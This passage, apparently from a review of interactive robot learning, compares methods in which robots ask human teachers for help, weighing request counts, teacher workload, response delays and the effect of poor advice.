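where C is the number of requests, L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the number of steps for which the teacher controls it. While training on the peg task, their robot made 0.88 requests per successful episode and the teacher controlled it for 43.6 steps. With SafeDAgger, there were 3.89 requests but only 19.8 steps of control. By this formula, Hoque and colleagues' method is less of a burden only if each switch costs more than about eight steps.

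A user study tested the effect of switching on ten people, who each looked after three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With SafeDAgger, participants helped 22.1 times on average and found 17.7 pairs of cards, and the robots completed 3.0 tasks. With the new method, participants helped 7.9 times and found 33.0 pairs, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks. When participants had no game and instead watched all the robots and decided for themselves when to help, the robots completed 5.1 tasks.

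People in Jiang and colleagues' study also found answering requests less tiring than watching for problems. On a standard questionnaire, they rated their workload at 51.5 without requests, 43.8 with the fixed rule and 39.5 with the learned policy. But the sessions lasted only ten minutes, so they can't show whether people start to ignore requests after several hours.

A teacher also takes time to respond. Jiang and colleagues' robot took an average of 11 seconds to resume after a request under the learned policy and 14 under the fixed rule, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their robot could wait, but a car at 60 mph travels about 300 metres in 11 seconds. The simulator in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* paused while the car waited for an answer. The algorithm only requires that the agent can stop acting. The agent keeps observing while it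 waits, matches a late answer to the latest state, and resumes on its own if the situation changes to one it is confident about.

Finally, the teacher may give bad advice. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, robots with the learned policy took 29 seconds to recover with help modelled on experts and 41 seconds with help modelled on novices. Help was still worthwhile on average. When the researchers replayed 40 situations with and without it, the robot explored 7.7 m² more with help.

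Under the learned policy, the robot asks for help less often when the predicted benefit is small. This makes sense for exploration, where a robot that carries on alone mostly risks wasting time. At a bridge that might collapse, doubt about whether the teacher can help would be a reason to stop, but this policy only lets the robot ask or carry on.
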